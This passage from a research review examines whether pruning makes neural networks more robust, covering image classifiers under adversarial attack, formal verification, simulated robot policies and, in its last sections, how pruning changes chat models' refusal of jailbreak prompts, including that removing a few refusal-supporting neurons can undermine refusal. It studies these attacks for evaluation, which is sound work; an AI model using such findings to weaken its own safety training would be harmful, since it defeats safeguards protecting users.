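The same pruning method can appear harmless or harmful depending on how well the dense network was trained. The table shows Zhao and Wressnegger's test results for HARP on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Adversarial training | Dense | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.30% | 45.58% | 34.32% |
| TRADES | 49.48% | 45.53% | 32.32% |
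| MART | 46.39% | 44.89% | 34.95% |

At 99% sparsity, the three networks are within 0.7 points of one another. Pruning seems to cause no loss after PGD training but a four-point loss after TRADES, only because TRADES produced a better dense network. One explanation for the similar scores at 99% sparsity is that the sparse networks have reached the limit of their capacity, which better training cannot raise.

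HYDRA's VGG16 results show the same effect. When Sehwag and colleagues used PGD training alone, robust accuracy rose from 44.2% in the dense network to 45.1% at 90% sparsity. When they used a newer method that adds extra images, it fell from 51.9% to 49.5%. Pruning appears to help only in the first case, although the sparse network was more robust in the second. Some reported gains from moderate sparsity may therefore occur because the dense networks had room for improvement, especially since pruned networks usually get additional training.

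This may also affect the HARP results in the benchmark. Piras and colleagues list the dense ResNet18 for HARP with 81.30% clean and 49.48% robust accuracy, the same as the TRADES network above. But the pruned networks have clean accuracies of over 83%, closer to the 82.89% of the dense network with PGD training. If the pruned networks also had PGD training, the right baseline for robust accuracy is 45.30%, and HARP lost no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to 99% sparsity. The gain on SVHN at 90% sparsity would shrink from 3.3 points to 1.8.

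A later experiment used TRADES throughout. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, reran HARP and HYDRA on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, HARP | 48.86% | 49.47% | 48.29% | 42.24% |
| ResNet18, HYDRA | 47.55% | 46.76% | 42.95% | 36.10% |
| VGG16, HARP | 45.20% | 45.53% | 44.74% | 41.38% |
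| VGG16, HYDRA | 44.63% | 43.07% | 40.75% | 33.24% |

With HARP, the robustness of both ResNet18 and VGG16 holds steady up to about 95% sparsity and then drops three to six points by 99%, so the plateau in the benchmark does not recur. Between 80% and 90% sparsity, ResNet18 gains 0.6 points, which is more than the variation between runs, and VGG16 gains 0.3 points, which is within it. With HYDRA, robustness already declines over this range.

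S2AP adds a step to methods like these. Because a small change in the scores can replace many of the selected weights, S2AP first shifts the scores in the direction that raises the adversarial loss, then updates them using the gradient at that worse point. This favours masks that still work after small changes in the scores. Together with a similar change to retraining, S2AP raised robust accuracy by roughly 0.3 to 1.3 points in these tests, but robust accuracy still fell as sparsity rose from 95% to 99%.

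### Removing filters instead of single weights

Structured pruning usually reduces robustness at much lower sparsity than pruning individual weights does. Sehwag and colleagues found that removing half of VGG16's filters lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51% to 34.7% with magnitude pruning and to 38.0% with HYDRA. Removing half the filters in every layer deletes about three quarters of the weights, since each layer loses half its inputs and half its outputs. Magnitude pruning of individual weights did similar damage only at 99% sparsity.

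The benchmark by Piras and colleagues includes both kinds of pruning at 90% sparsity, again on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Method | ResNet18, single weights | ResNet18, filters | VGG16, single weights | VGG16, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40% | 41.59% | 42.83% | 35.62% |
| Robust-ADMM | 43.68% | 37.30% | 39.92% | 31.79% |
| PwoA | 45.35% | 28.56% | 30.49% | 18.39% |
| TwinRep | 42.93% | 44.30% | 41.84% | 42.14% |

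Three of the four methods lose between 4 and 17 points when they remove filters instead of individual weights. PwoA's ResNet18 falls to about the same level at 90% sparsity with filter pruning as at 99% with weight pruning, a tenfold difference in compression ratio.

TwinRep is slightly better at removing filters, possibly because it uses a different factorisation for them. It multiplies each layer's weights by a trainable square matrix that mixes the output channels. Li and colleagues argue that each remaining channel can then carry information from the pruned ones. Its ResNet18 lost only 1.3 points between 50% and 90% sparsity, so an early collapse is not inevitable even with structured pruning.

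### The range below 90% sparsity

The benchmark tests unstructured pruning only at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity, so it omits the moderate range where Guo et al. and others expect robustness to rise. A network that is four points less robust at 90% sparsity than when dense could have been two points more robust at 50%, and the benchmark results would not show it. The structured tests start at 50%, but they remove whole filters, so they may not show a rise that occurs when individual weights are pruned.

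There is less evidence for sparsity below 90%. The S2AP tests on convolutional networks begin at 80%. Dangarikar and Merkel's retrained MNIST networks cover 20% to 80%, and their robust accuracy stays within about a point of the dense network's up to 60% sparsity. Results vary by 0.9 to 1.5 points between runs, so those differences are too small to count as a gain. They fit a plateau better than a peak, but MNIST is an easy task on which even a small network has more weights than it needs.

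The perturbation budget could also shift the turning point. When Piras and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against the budget for three of the best methods, HARP was the most robust at small budgets, Flying Bird only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA at large budgets. The turning point measured at 8/255 may therefore fall at a different sparsity than one measured at half or twice that budget.

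## Whether the gains survive strong attacks and formal verification

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can rise at moderate sparsity either because the pruned network is harder to fool or because the attack missed more of the perturbations that fool it. Stronger attacks tighten this bound. Formal verification gives a lower bound by proving for individual images that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

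### How a weak attack can show a false gain

FGSM takes one full-budget step, so it tries just one altered version of each image. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and, along the direction of that step, the correct class's score leads by 1 at the original image, trails by 0.5 after a change of 4/255 and leads by 0.3 at 8/255. The image counts as robust under FGSM, although a perturbation half the allowed size makes the network misclassify it. PGD, with its smaller steps, would probably find that perturbation. Pruning and retraining can make the scores vary in this way, which raises accuracy under FGSM without moving the decision boundary further from the image.

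Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) recall in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks* that several early defences worked only by obscuring the gradient and failed against attacks adapted to them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the standard precautions as using several kinds of attack, adapting them to the defence and checking that they have converged.

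The accuracy of naturally trained networks, dense or sparse, usually falls to almost zero under strong attacks at the usual budgets. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), 20-step PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of a dense, naturally trained ResNet18 to 0%. Natural training does not ensure that the decision boundary is at least 8/255 away from the images, and for most images it is much closer. If pruning doubled the smallest perturbation that fools the network from 1/255 to 2/255 for every image, robust accuracy would rise from 0% to 100% at a budget of 1.5/255 but stay at 0% at 8/255. The gains that Guo and colleagues measured with FGSM may reflect such an increase. Their DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner distances also support this, but a slightly larger distance is not a usable defence.

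Sazdar and colleagues recently reported gains at 80% sparsity that are somewhat more credible, because they tested against PGD as well as FGSM, each at five strengths. But their dense baseline had only ordinary training, so it was easy to beat.

### Pruning without adversarial training

Jordao and Pedrini propose pruning itself as a defence. They pruned naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks in one shot, retrained them on clean images for 200 epochs and tested them with FGSM at 8/255. The table shows the change in accuracy under attack, in percentage points. They did not remove layers from VGG16 because it has no skip connections.

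| Network | Filters removed | Layers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | +3.68 | +3.20 | +0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.64 | +1.44 | +1.05 |
| VGG16 | −2.21 | – | – |

In one study, removing 10% of ResNet56's filters raised its accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, from 21.60% to 25.28%. Extra training does not fully explain this, because the pruned design still gained 1.64 or 3.64 points, depending on the schedule, when trained from new random weights. But stronger attacks with the same perturbation budget leave naturally trained networks with almost no accuracy, so most of the original 21.60% was probably due to FGSM failing to find adversarial examples that exist, and the gain may be too. Piras and colleagues criticise the study for relying on a single-step attack. Its other tests, which covered part of each image with a black square or applied changes such as blur,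 did not search for the worst perturbation.

Two further experiments in the study weaken the case that pruning made the network more robust. The pruned network was 32.73% accurate on FGSM images made for the dense ResNet56, which Jordao and Pedrini count in favour of pruning. However, the dense network was 33.91% accurate on images made for the pruned one. Each network resisted the other's adversarial examples about equally well, so pruning seems to have changed which perturbations fool the network.

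They also deleted single filters without any retraining. For about 80% of the filters, this raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by at most one point. They counted any rise, however small. Accuracy under FGSM probably shifts with almost any small change to the network, since it is hard to believe that four filters in five each make the network more fragile.

### Published scores under PGD and AutoAttack

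PGD can also miss adversarial examples, even with many steps. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 pruning methods, of which only nine were tested with AutoAttack in their original papers, partly because a few of the papers predate AutoAttack. Three were tested using PGD with fewer than ten steps. For some methods with only PGD scores published at a given sparsity, Piras and colleagues compared those scores with their own AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10.

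| Method and network | Weight sparsity | Published, PGD | Retested, AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep, ResNet18 | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| Robust Bird, ResNet18 | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| Flying Bird, ResNet18 | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| Flying Bird, VGG16 | 90% | 48.45% | 43.95% | 4.50 |
| TwinRep, ResNet18 | 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |

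Across all of Piras and colleagues' comparisons, including filter pruning, the published scores were about 2 to 6 points higher than the ones they measured. The gap reflects both the attack and any failure to reproduce the original networks, which they rebuilt from the published code.

Testing one network under both attacks avoids that problem. In the study by Fu and colleagues, an adversarially trained dense ResNet18 scored 50.19% under 20-step PGD and 46.39% under AutoAttack. Their dense WideResNet32 scored 52.27% and 49.66%. PGD therefore overestimates the robustness of dense baselines too, here by 3.8 and 2.6 points.

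PGD can overestimate the robustness of dense and sparse networks by different amounts, which distorts the measured difference between them. Fu and colleagues tested a ResNet18 subnetwork at 80% sparsity that was 2.1 points behind the dense network under PGD and 3.8 points behind under AutoAttack. A shift of 1.7 points could create or erase the gains of about one point that studies often report at moderate sparsity.

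Comparing scores from different attacks is even more misleading. TwinRep's 49.30% under PGD is 2.9 points above the AutoAttack score of Fu and colleagues' dense ResNet18, but TwinRep scores 3.5 points lower when both networks are tested with AutoAttack. The networks come from different studies, so this example shows only how large the error from mixing attacks can be.

Random variation between training runs can also be as large as the claimed gains. In Piras and colleagues' S2AP experiments, HYDRA's AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet18 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points at 80% sparsity and 1.3 to 1.4 points at 90% and above. A single run of a method that varies this much cannot establish a one-point gain, regardless of which attack is used.

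### Robust subnetworks in untrained networks

Fu and colleagues found robust subnetworks, which they call robust scratch tickets, inside untrained networks. They searched for a mask much as HYDRA does, using adversarial examples from seven-step PGD, but did not train the remaining weights afterwards. At 60% to 95% sparsity, these subnetworks were about as robust as adversarially trained dense networks.

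Robustness rises with sparsity here, but only because training consists solely of choosing which weights to keep. At 0% sparsity the network keeps all its random weights, so it mostly guesses. The experiment shows that an adversarial search for a mask can produce robustness, as Sehwag and colleagues' search did in a frozen VGG16. It provides little evidence that setting weights to zero makes an already trained network more robust.

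Later tests of the method gave very different AutoAttack scores for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 45.30% | 45.75% | – |
| Benchmark by Piras and colleagues | 14.31% | 16.76% | 15.16% |
| Retest by Liu and colleagues | – | – | 31.98% |

Piras and colleagues acknowledge that their reproduction of the method fell about 15 points short, and they invite the original networks for retesting. At 90% sparsity, however, the gap is 31 points. Most likely the search in the retest failed to find a good mask. Both tests used AutoAttack at 8/255, so the choice of attack cannot explain the gap. The benchmark network's clean accuracy was only 60.9%, whereas the original ResNet18 subnetwork at 80% sparsity was within 2.5 points of the dense network's 81.7%. Liu and colleagues, who ran the official code, got twice the benchmark's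 score at 99% sparsity.

Under a strong attack, the best sparsity still depends heavily on how the remaining weights are spread across layers. One study fixed every weight of a ResNet34 at +1 or −1 and searched for a mask that selects which weights to keep. With equal sparsity in every layer, the subnetworks' accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.23% at 80% sparsity, 42.13% at 90% and 34.57% at 99%. With nearly equal numbers of weights kept in each layer, accuracy was only 15.03% at 80% sparsity but 44.88% at 99%.

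One apparent gain in the original study seems to come from a failed attack. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2.00, the ResNet18 subnetwork at 80% sparsity scored 42.51% and the dense network 39.04%. That budget allows many more perturbations than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and it includes all of those, since their ℓ2 length is at most 1.74. Yet the subnetwork scored almost the same under AutoAttack at 8/255, 42.55%. The ℓ2 attack probably missed many perturbations that would have fooled the subnetwork.

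Liu and colleagues also compared several methods at 99% sparsity with dense networks, all under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, adversarially trained | 41.50% | 43.26% | 43.24% |
| Flying Bird | 42.15% | 45.86% | 35.91% |
| HYDRA | 40.20% | 42.73% | 44.14% |
| Robust scratch ticket | 31.98% | 34.95% | 35.40% |
| Mask over weights of +1 and −1 | 39.65% | 45.06% | 42.72% |

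Some gains survive AutoAttack, the largest being Flying Bird's 2.6 points on ResNet34. But no method gains on all three networks, and Flying Bird loses more than seven points on ResNet50. The dense baselines are also weak. The dense ResNet18 scored 41.50%, compared with 46.39% in the study by Fu and colleagues and up to 49.48% in the benchmark, so better dense training might remove these gains. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the best sparse ResNet34 scored 43.18%, well below the dense network's 53.92%.

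### How pruning can help a verifier

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class. A network's robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack.

ReLU neurons make these proofs hard. For each neuron, the verifier calculates the range of values that the weighted sum of its inputs can take within the budget. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron is stable and behaves as a linear function. If the range includes zero, the neuron is unstable, meaning the perturbation can switch it on or off. The verifier must either use a looser approximation or treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. Twenty unstable neurons can require up to 2²⁰ cases, about a million.

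Deleting weights narrows these ranges. If each input to a layer can vary by up to r either side of its central value, a neuron's sum can vary by up to r times the sum of its absolute weights. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 1 and −0.5, its inputs are centred on 0.5 and 0.6, and r = 0.2. Its sum is centred on 0.2 and can vary by 0.3, so it ranges from −0.1 to 0.5 and the neuron is unstable. Without the second weight, the sum ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and the neuron is always on. Pruning can also shift a sum towards zero and make a stable neuron unstable, but narrower ranges generally help.

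Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, tested this on a seven-layer convolutional network. In each of 16 rounds, they removed 20% of the surviving convolutional weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained. They left the fully connected layers dense, so removing 97% of the convolutional weights gives an overall weight sparsity of only about 67%, going by the layer sizes.

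The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Beta-CROWN, a verifier that can determine whether a network is robust on any given image if it has enough time, was run on the first 200 test images for up to 300 seconds each. Certified training, unlike adversarial training, lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training and pruning | Convolutional weights removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
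|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, dense | 0% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 278.9 |
| Adversarial, magnitude | 97% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135.3 |
| Certified, dense | 0% | 54.1% | – | 43.0% | 6.7 |
| Certified, magnitude | 87% | 61.0% | – | 50.1% | 6.7 |
| Certified, magnitude with stability penalty | 79% | 62.2% | – | 51.2% | 6.1 |

### Whether the certified gain lies in the network

After adversarial training, pruning mainly makes the network easier to verify. It raised certified accuracy by 22 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 13 and clean accuracy by 20. The verifier spent an average of 279 of the permitted 300 seconds on the dense network, so it must have run out of time on most images. The dense network's certified accuracy of 1.5% is therefore a very poor measure of its robustness. On images of clothing and on SVHN, magnitude pruning also raised certified accuracy and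 lowered accuracy under attack.

After certified training, pruning seems to have made the network itself more robust. Verifying the dense network took 6.7 seconds per image on average, so no more than about 2% of images can have reached the 300-second limit. If the verifier reached a definite result for the rest, the dense network's robust accuracy on these images was at most about 45%, below the 50.1% certified for the pruned network. However, clean accuracy rose by nearly as much as certified accuracy, so pruning may mostly have helped the network learn the task under a demanding form of training.

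The share of unstable neurons generally fell as Li and colleagues pruned further, which is consistent with the faster verification of the adversarially trained networks. They also added a training penalty on unstable neurons, weighted towards those in less important channels, which gave the best certified result in the table. An older penalty that does not depend on channel importance made neurons even more stable, but certified accuracy was only 46.3%, lower than with plain magnitude pruning. Stability makes a network less expressive, because a network whose neurons were all stable would be linear throughout the perturbation budget and could represent only simple boundaries there.

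The size of the certified gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues report the best result from all the pruning rounds, chosen on the same 200 images, which favours the pruned networks. The choice of verifier also affected the result almost as much as pruning did. CROWN, a faster verifier that does not split cases, certified 43.6% for the magnitude-pruned network, 6.5 points less than Beta-CROWN did.

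At the more common budget of 8/255, magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8%, and the stability penalty brought it to 31.5%. The pruning procedure also affected the results. When Li and colleagues pruned a larger SVHN network once by magnitude and retrained it without resetting the weights, certified accuracy rose from 49.0% to 49.5% at 90% sparsity and fell to 47.5% at 99%.

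## Whether the pattern holds for control policies and language models

Most research on pruning and robustness uses image classifiers, where the attacker changes pixels within a fixed budget and the correct answer stays the same. A control policy, which chooses a robot's movements from its sensor readings, faces much the same kind of attack, but a chat model that should refuse harmful requests faces a different kind. In one study, moderate pruning made simulated robots more robust, although the best sparsity is uncertain. An early report that light pruning makes chat models refuse more harmful requests has found little support since.

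### A bound that pruning can only lower

Pedley and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, an attacker gives the policy a false observation within distance ε of the robot's true state. The policy acts on it, but the true state determines what happens next, so one bad movement can leave the robot worse off for many steps.

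For a policy with fixed weights, they prove that

largest loss of expected reward under attack ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

Here α depends on the largest possible reward and on how heavily future rewards are discounted, and c depends on how random the policy's actions are. L̃ is an upper bound on the policy network's Lipschitz constant. For each layer, it uses the smaller of the Frobenius norm and √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖_∞), where ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights and ‖W‖_∞ is the largest row sum. Deleting a weight cannot raise either quantity, so it cannot raise the bound. The spectral norm would give a tighter bound, but pruning can raise the spectral norm, as shown earlier.

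The paper's title, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, claims more than this, because pruning lowers an upper bound on the loss, not necessarily the loss itself. The bound is also far too high to be useful here. With the settings in the experiments, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward R and c is about 4. At the budget of 0.075 for one of the robots, this makes the bound about 5,900 · R · L̃. But the total discounted reward always lies between −100 · R and 100 · R, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 · R. The bound is informative only if L̃ is below about 0.034, which would mean that the policy's actions hardly depend on its observations. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. They derive a tighter one for individual states, but pruning does not always lower it.

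The theorem also does not account for performance lost to pruning. If pruning deleted every weight, L̃ would be zero and false observations would have no effect, because the policy would ignore all observations, but the robot would still fall over. The theorem does not cover retraining either.

### Why an intermediate sparsity can be best

A further theorem includes the lost performance. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it collects than some reference policy. For a pruned policy under attack,

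regret ≤ clean regret before pruning + α · c · S · ‖Δθ‖ + α · c · L̃′ · ε

where ‖Δθ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the deleted weights, S measures how strongly the policy's outputs react to changes in the weights, and L̃′ is the value of L̃ after pruning. The first term is fixed. Pruning tends to raise the second term and lowers the third, so their sum can be smallest at some intermediate sparsity.

For example, suppose a policy has three layers of normally distributed weights, magnitude pruning removes the same share from each, S stays constant, and L̃ shrinks in line with the sums of absolute weights. The table scales the second term so that it would reach 1 if pruning removed every weight, and the third so that it equals 1 before pruning.

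| Weight sparsity | Performance loss | Effect of attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The sum is lowest at around 70% sparsity. If the performance loss were twice as large, the sum would be 1.04 at 40% and 1.13 at 70%, and the dense policy would have the lowest bound. An intermediate sparsity can therefore minimise the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that one will. The sum is also only an upper bound, so the sparsity that minimises it may not be best for a real policy.

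### Experiments with simulated robots

Pedley and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They began pruning after the first quarter of training and raised the sparsity gradually, with five random seeds per setting. The dense policies had the same training length and a penalty for reacting to small changes in their observations. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from extra training or an undefended dense baseline, which are problems in several studies of image classifiers.

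They define the best sparsity as the one with the highest average of clean and robust returns, where a return is the total reward in a run. They found it to be about 30–50% for Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% for HalfCheetah. At those levels, robust returns were 1.1 to 1.6 times those of the dense policy. In Walker2d, robustness rose with sparsity at first, then collapsed past 50%.

In the paper's own table of results, only four of the 12 combinations of robot and pruning rule have a best sparsity inside the stated range. The figures below are for two of the four pruning rules, with the dense policy's returns set to 1.

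| Robot | Pruning rule | Best sparsity | Clean return | Average robust return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Magnitude | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Walker2d | Magnitude | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah | Magnitude | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |

Magnitude pruning in Walker2d did best at 70% sparsity, well above the level at which the collapse was reported. With only five seeds, choosing the best of many sparsities after seeing the results also makes the gains look larger than they are. When Pedley and colleagues looked at the worst seed instead of the average, seven of the 12 combinations scored below the dense baseline, and magnitude pruning in Walker2d scored 0.53.

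Some of the gain in robust return comes from better control in general. On Walker2d, magnitude pruning raised the clean return by 33% but the robust return by only 24%, so the pruned policy kept a smaller share of its clean return under attack than the unpruned policy did. HalfCheetah gives clearer evidence of robustness, because magnitude pruning raised its robust return by 23% and hardly changed its clean return.

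Random pruning has the highest average robust return for all three robots, although Pedley and colleagues call it the least reliable rule. Gilles found the opposite in image classifiers, except at low sparsity. The robot result would fit the norm-based explanation, because random pruning lowers weight norms faster. Measuring the norms of the trained policies could test that.

The gains also depended on the attack. In Hopper, pruning 40–60% of the weights added several hundred points of reward under two attacks. One searches for the observation that changes the policy's actions most, and the other uses a separately learned estimate of future reward to find the observation that leads to the worst action. Gains were smaller and less consistent under value-guided attacks, which search for observations to which the policy's own value network gives low values. Pedley and colleagues suggest that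 pruning lowers overall sensitivity but leaves some specific weaknesses. They also pruned the value network, so the dense and pruned policies did not face the same value-guided attack. They leave to future work attacks that adapt to the pruned policy.

### Why refusal is not robust accuracy

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around that training. Researchers usually measure resistance to jailbreaks by the refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer. The refusal rate differs in several ways from robust accuracy within a perturbation budget.

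A jailbreak can add paragraphs of text around a request, so the change to the input is not limited to a small ε. Without such a limit, it is unclear what a safe radius of margin/L means. Most tests also use a fixed list of prompts instead of searching for the most effective prompt against each model, so they resemble the transfer tests on image classifiers more than direct attacks.

The two measures also score useless models differently. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has a robust accuracy of 10%, but a chat model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. A refusal rate therefore needs to be reported with the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

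### Light pruning of chat models

The best-known evidence that pruning can strengthen refusal comes from *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024). They tested three chat models from 2023, each with seven billion weights: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They pruned the attention layers, which control how each word draws on the others, to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity without retraining the models. Their pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights.

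The jailbreak test combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak templates, giving 2,250 prompts. LLaMA-2's refusals rose by 8.5% on average across five categories of harm. Refusals peaked at 20% sparsity and fell below the unpruned model's level at 30%. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused least to begin with, did not improve. Attention layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so 20% sparsity in those layers removes about 6% of the whole model. Pruning the other layers, or all of them, worked less well.

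Two further tests are less convincing. On a public set of harmful requests combined with the same templates, LLaMA-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts before pruning, 5,706 at 20% sparsity and 5,695 at 30%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Hasan and colleagues also ran an automated attack separately against each version of LLaMA-2, using ten requests. It succeeded four times against the dense model and five, four, zero and four times at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. They report the result at 30% as statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives p of about 0.09. That result was also the most favourable of four comparisons, and it conflicts with the main test, in which 30% sparsity made the model worse.

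Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning acts as regularization, which makes the model less sensitive to unusual text. In the pruned models, the words of the harmful request drew less on the surrounding template, and this effect also peaked at 20% sparsity. That supports their explanation, but pruning could have caused both changes independently. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), an overview of models that run on small devices, argues instead that pruning makes jailbreaks harder to recognise because it brings the internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts closer together.

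### Later tests mostly show weaker refusal

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned LLaMA-2 and Llama 3 chat models to 50% sparsity and attacked them by adding text to harmful requests. After pruning with Wanda, the attacks succeeded 24% of the time on LLaMA-2, up from 9%, and 13% of the time on Llama 3, up from 1%. After magnitude pruning, they succeeded 35% of the time on LLaMA-2.

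Wanda uses sample text to measure the size of each weight's inputs, and the choice of text made a large difference. When Chhabra and Khalili used harmful requests followed by refusals instead of ordinary instructions, the success rates were only 13% and 4%. The share of weights removed was the same, so sparsity alone cannot explain the loss.

They also traced refusal to a single direction in each model's activations, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In four of the five pruned models, the most effective direction came from a different layer or word position than in the dense model. In the four quantized models, which store every weight less precisely instead of deleting some, it came from the same layer and position. They link the change in the pruned models to the loss of refusals. However, the one pruned model without this change, a version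 of Llama 3, lost more refusals than the pruned version of Llama 3 that had it.

A sparsity of 50% is far above the range in which Hasan and colleagues found a benefit, so over-pruning alone could explain these losses. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) also tested light pruning in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, which makes their study a closer comparison. They used Wanda to prune LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images, and tested it on 420 harmful inputs. Another language model sorted the answers into three groups.

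| Weight sparsity | Coherent refusal | Incoherent answer | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Refusals fall with each increase in sparsity. The two-point drop at 10% sparsity is within sampling error for 420 inputs, but the seven-point drop at 30% is harder to explain that way. LLaVA refused few requests even before pruning, so the result may still be compatible with Hasan and colleagues' finding that only models with strong safety training benefit from pruning. No published study appears to have repeated their test of light, attention-only pruning on newer chat models.

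### Why a less capable model can seem safer

When LLaVA gives a coherent answer, it complies with harmful requests more often at 50% sparsity than when dense, and its refusal rate falls from 39% to 28%. Its overall rate of harmful compliance is about five points lower than the dense model's, but only because 22% of its answers are incoherent.

How researchers score incoherent answers can therefore decide whether pruning seems to help. Chhabra and Khalili count an attack as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase, so gibberish makes a model look less safe. The same model looks safer under a test that counts an attack as successful only if the answer is both harmful and useful. Hasan and colleagues count incomplete or irrelevant answers as failures to refuse, so poor answer quality alone cannot explain the gain they found for LLaMA-2.

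von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, compared safety with general ability across several kinds of compression. At 50% sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 100% of its original safety score but only 40–48% of its reasoning score. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 77–78% of its safety score and 76–79% of its reasoning score. Across 17 compressed models, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, so ordinary benchmarks could not indicate whether a model was still safe.

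Loss of ability might also raise a safety score, as Qwen's results illustrate. von Rad and colleagues tested a stricter pruning pattern that deletes two weights in every group of four, again giving 50% sparsity. Qwen then kept only 47–51% of its reasoning score, but its safety score rose to 89–92% of the original. The weaker model may have refused more often or given worse answers to harmful requests, but the combined score does not separate these effects.

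Even a score that includes harmless prompts can stay almost the same when a model's refusals change a lot. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole blocks of layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Before retraining, the share of unsafe prompts refused fell from 66–97% across the models to 29–51%. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and one form of retraining, it refused 50% and 6%. The average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered was 73% before and 72% after.

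### Which parts of the image-classifier account carry over

The norm-based explanation applies most directly to control policies, because their inputs are also lists of numbers that can be perturbed only within a fixed budget. It has a similar weakness there, because a policy that reacts less to false observations may also react less to true ones.

For language models, the closest counterpart to robust accuracy is performance on ordinary tasks when someone alters the wording but not the correct answer. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, 2026) included this in a robustness score that also covers unfamiliar kinds of input. Pruning individual weights without retraining lowered the score from 71.6% to about 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 67.1% to 59–61% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 68.9% to about 64% for Gemma-1.1-7B. They did not test a range of light sparsities, so their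 results cannot show whether light pruning raises the score. Like robust accuracy, the score can fall because the model has become worse at the task.

Refusal also depends on which weights are removed. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports refusal rates up to 50% higher at 30% pruning when the method spares the parts of the model that support refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, note that removing a few neurons that support refusal can substantially undermine it, and they make the model less vulnerable to this by training other parts to take over. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal mainly in the middle of the network and in the layers between the attention layers. This might explain why Hasan and colleagues had the best results when they pruned only attention.

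Refusal may be less concentrated in some models. When Elluru and colleagues pruned only the 30 components of LLaVA that seemed most important for refusal, the model refused 32.5% of harmful requests, compared with 32.6% when they pruned random components.

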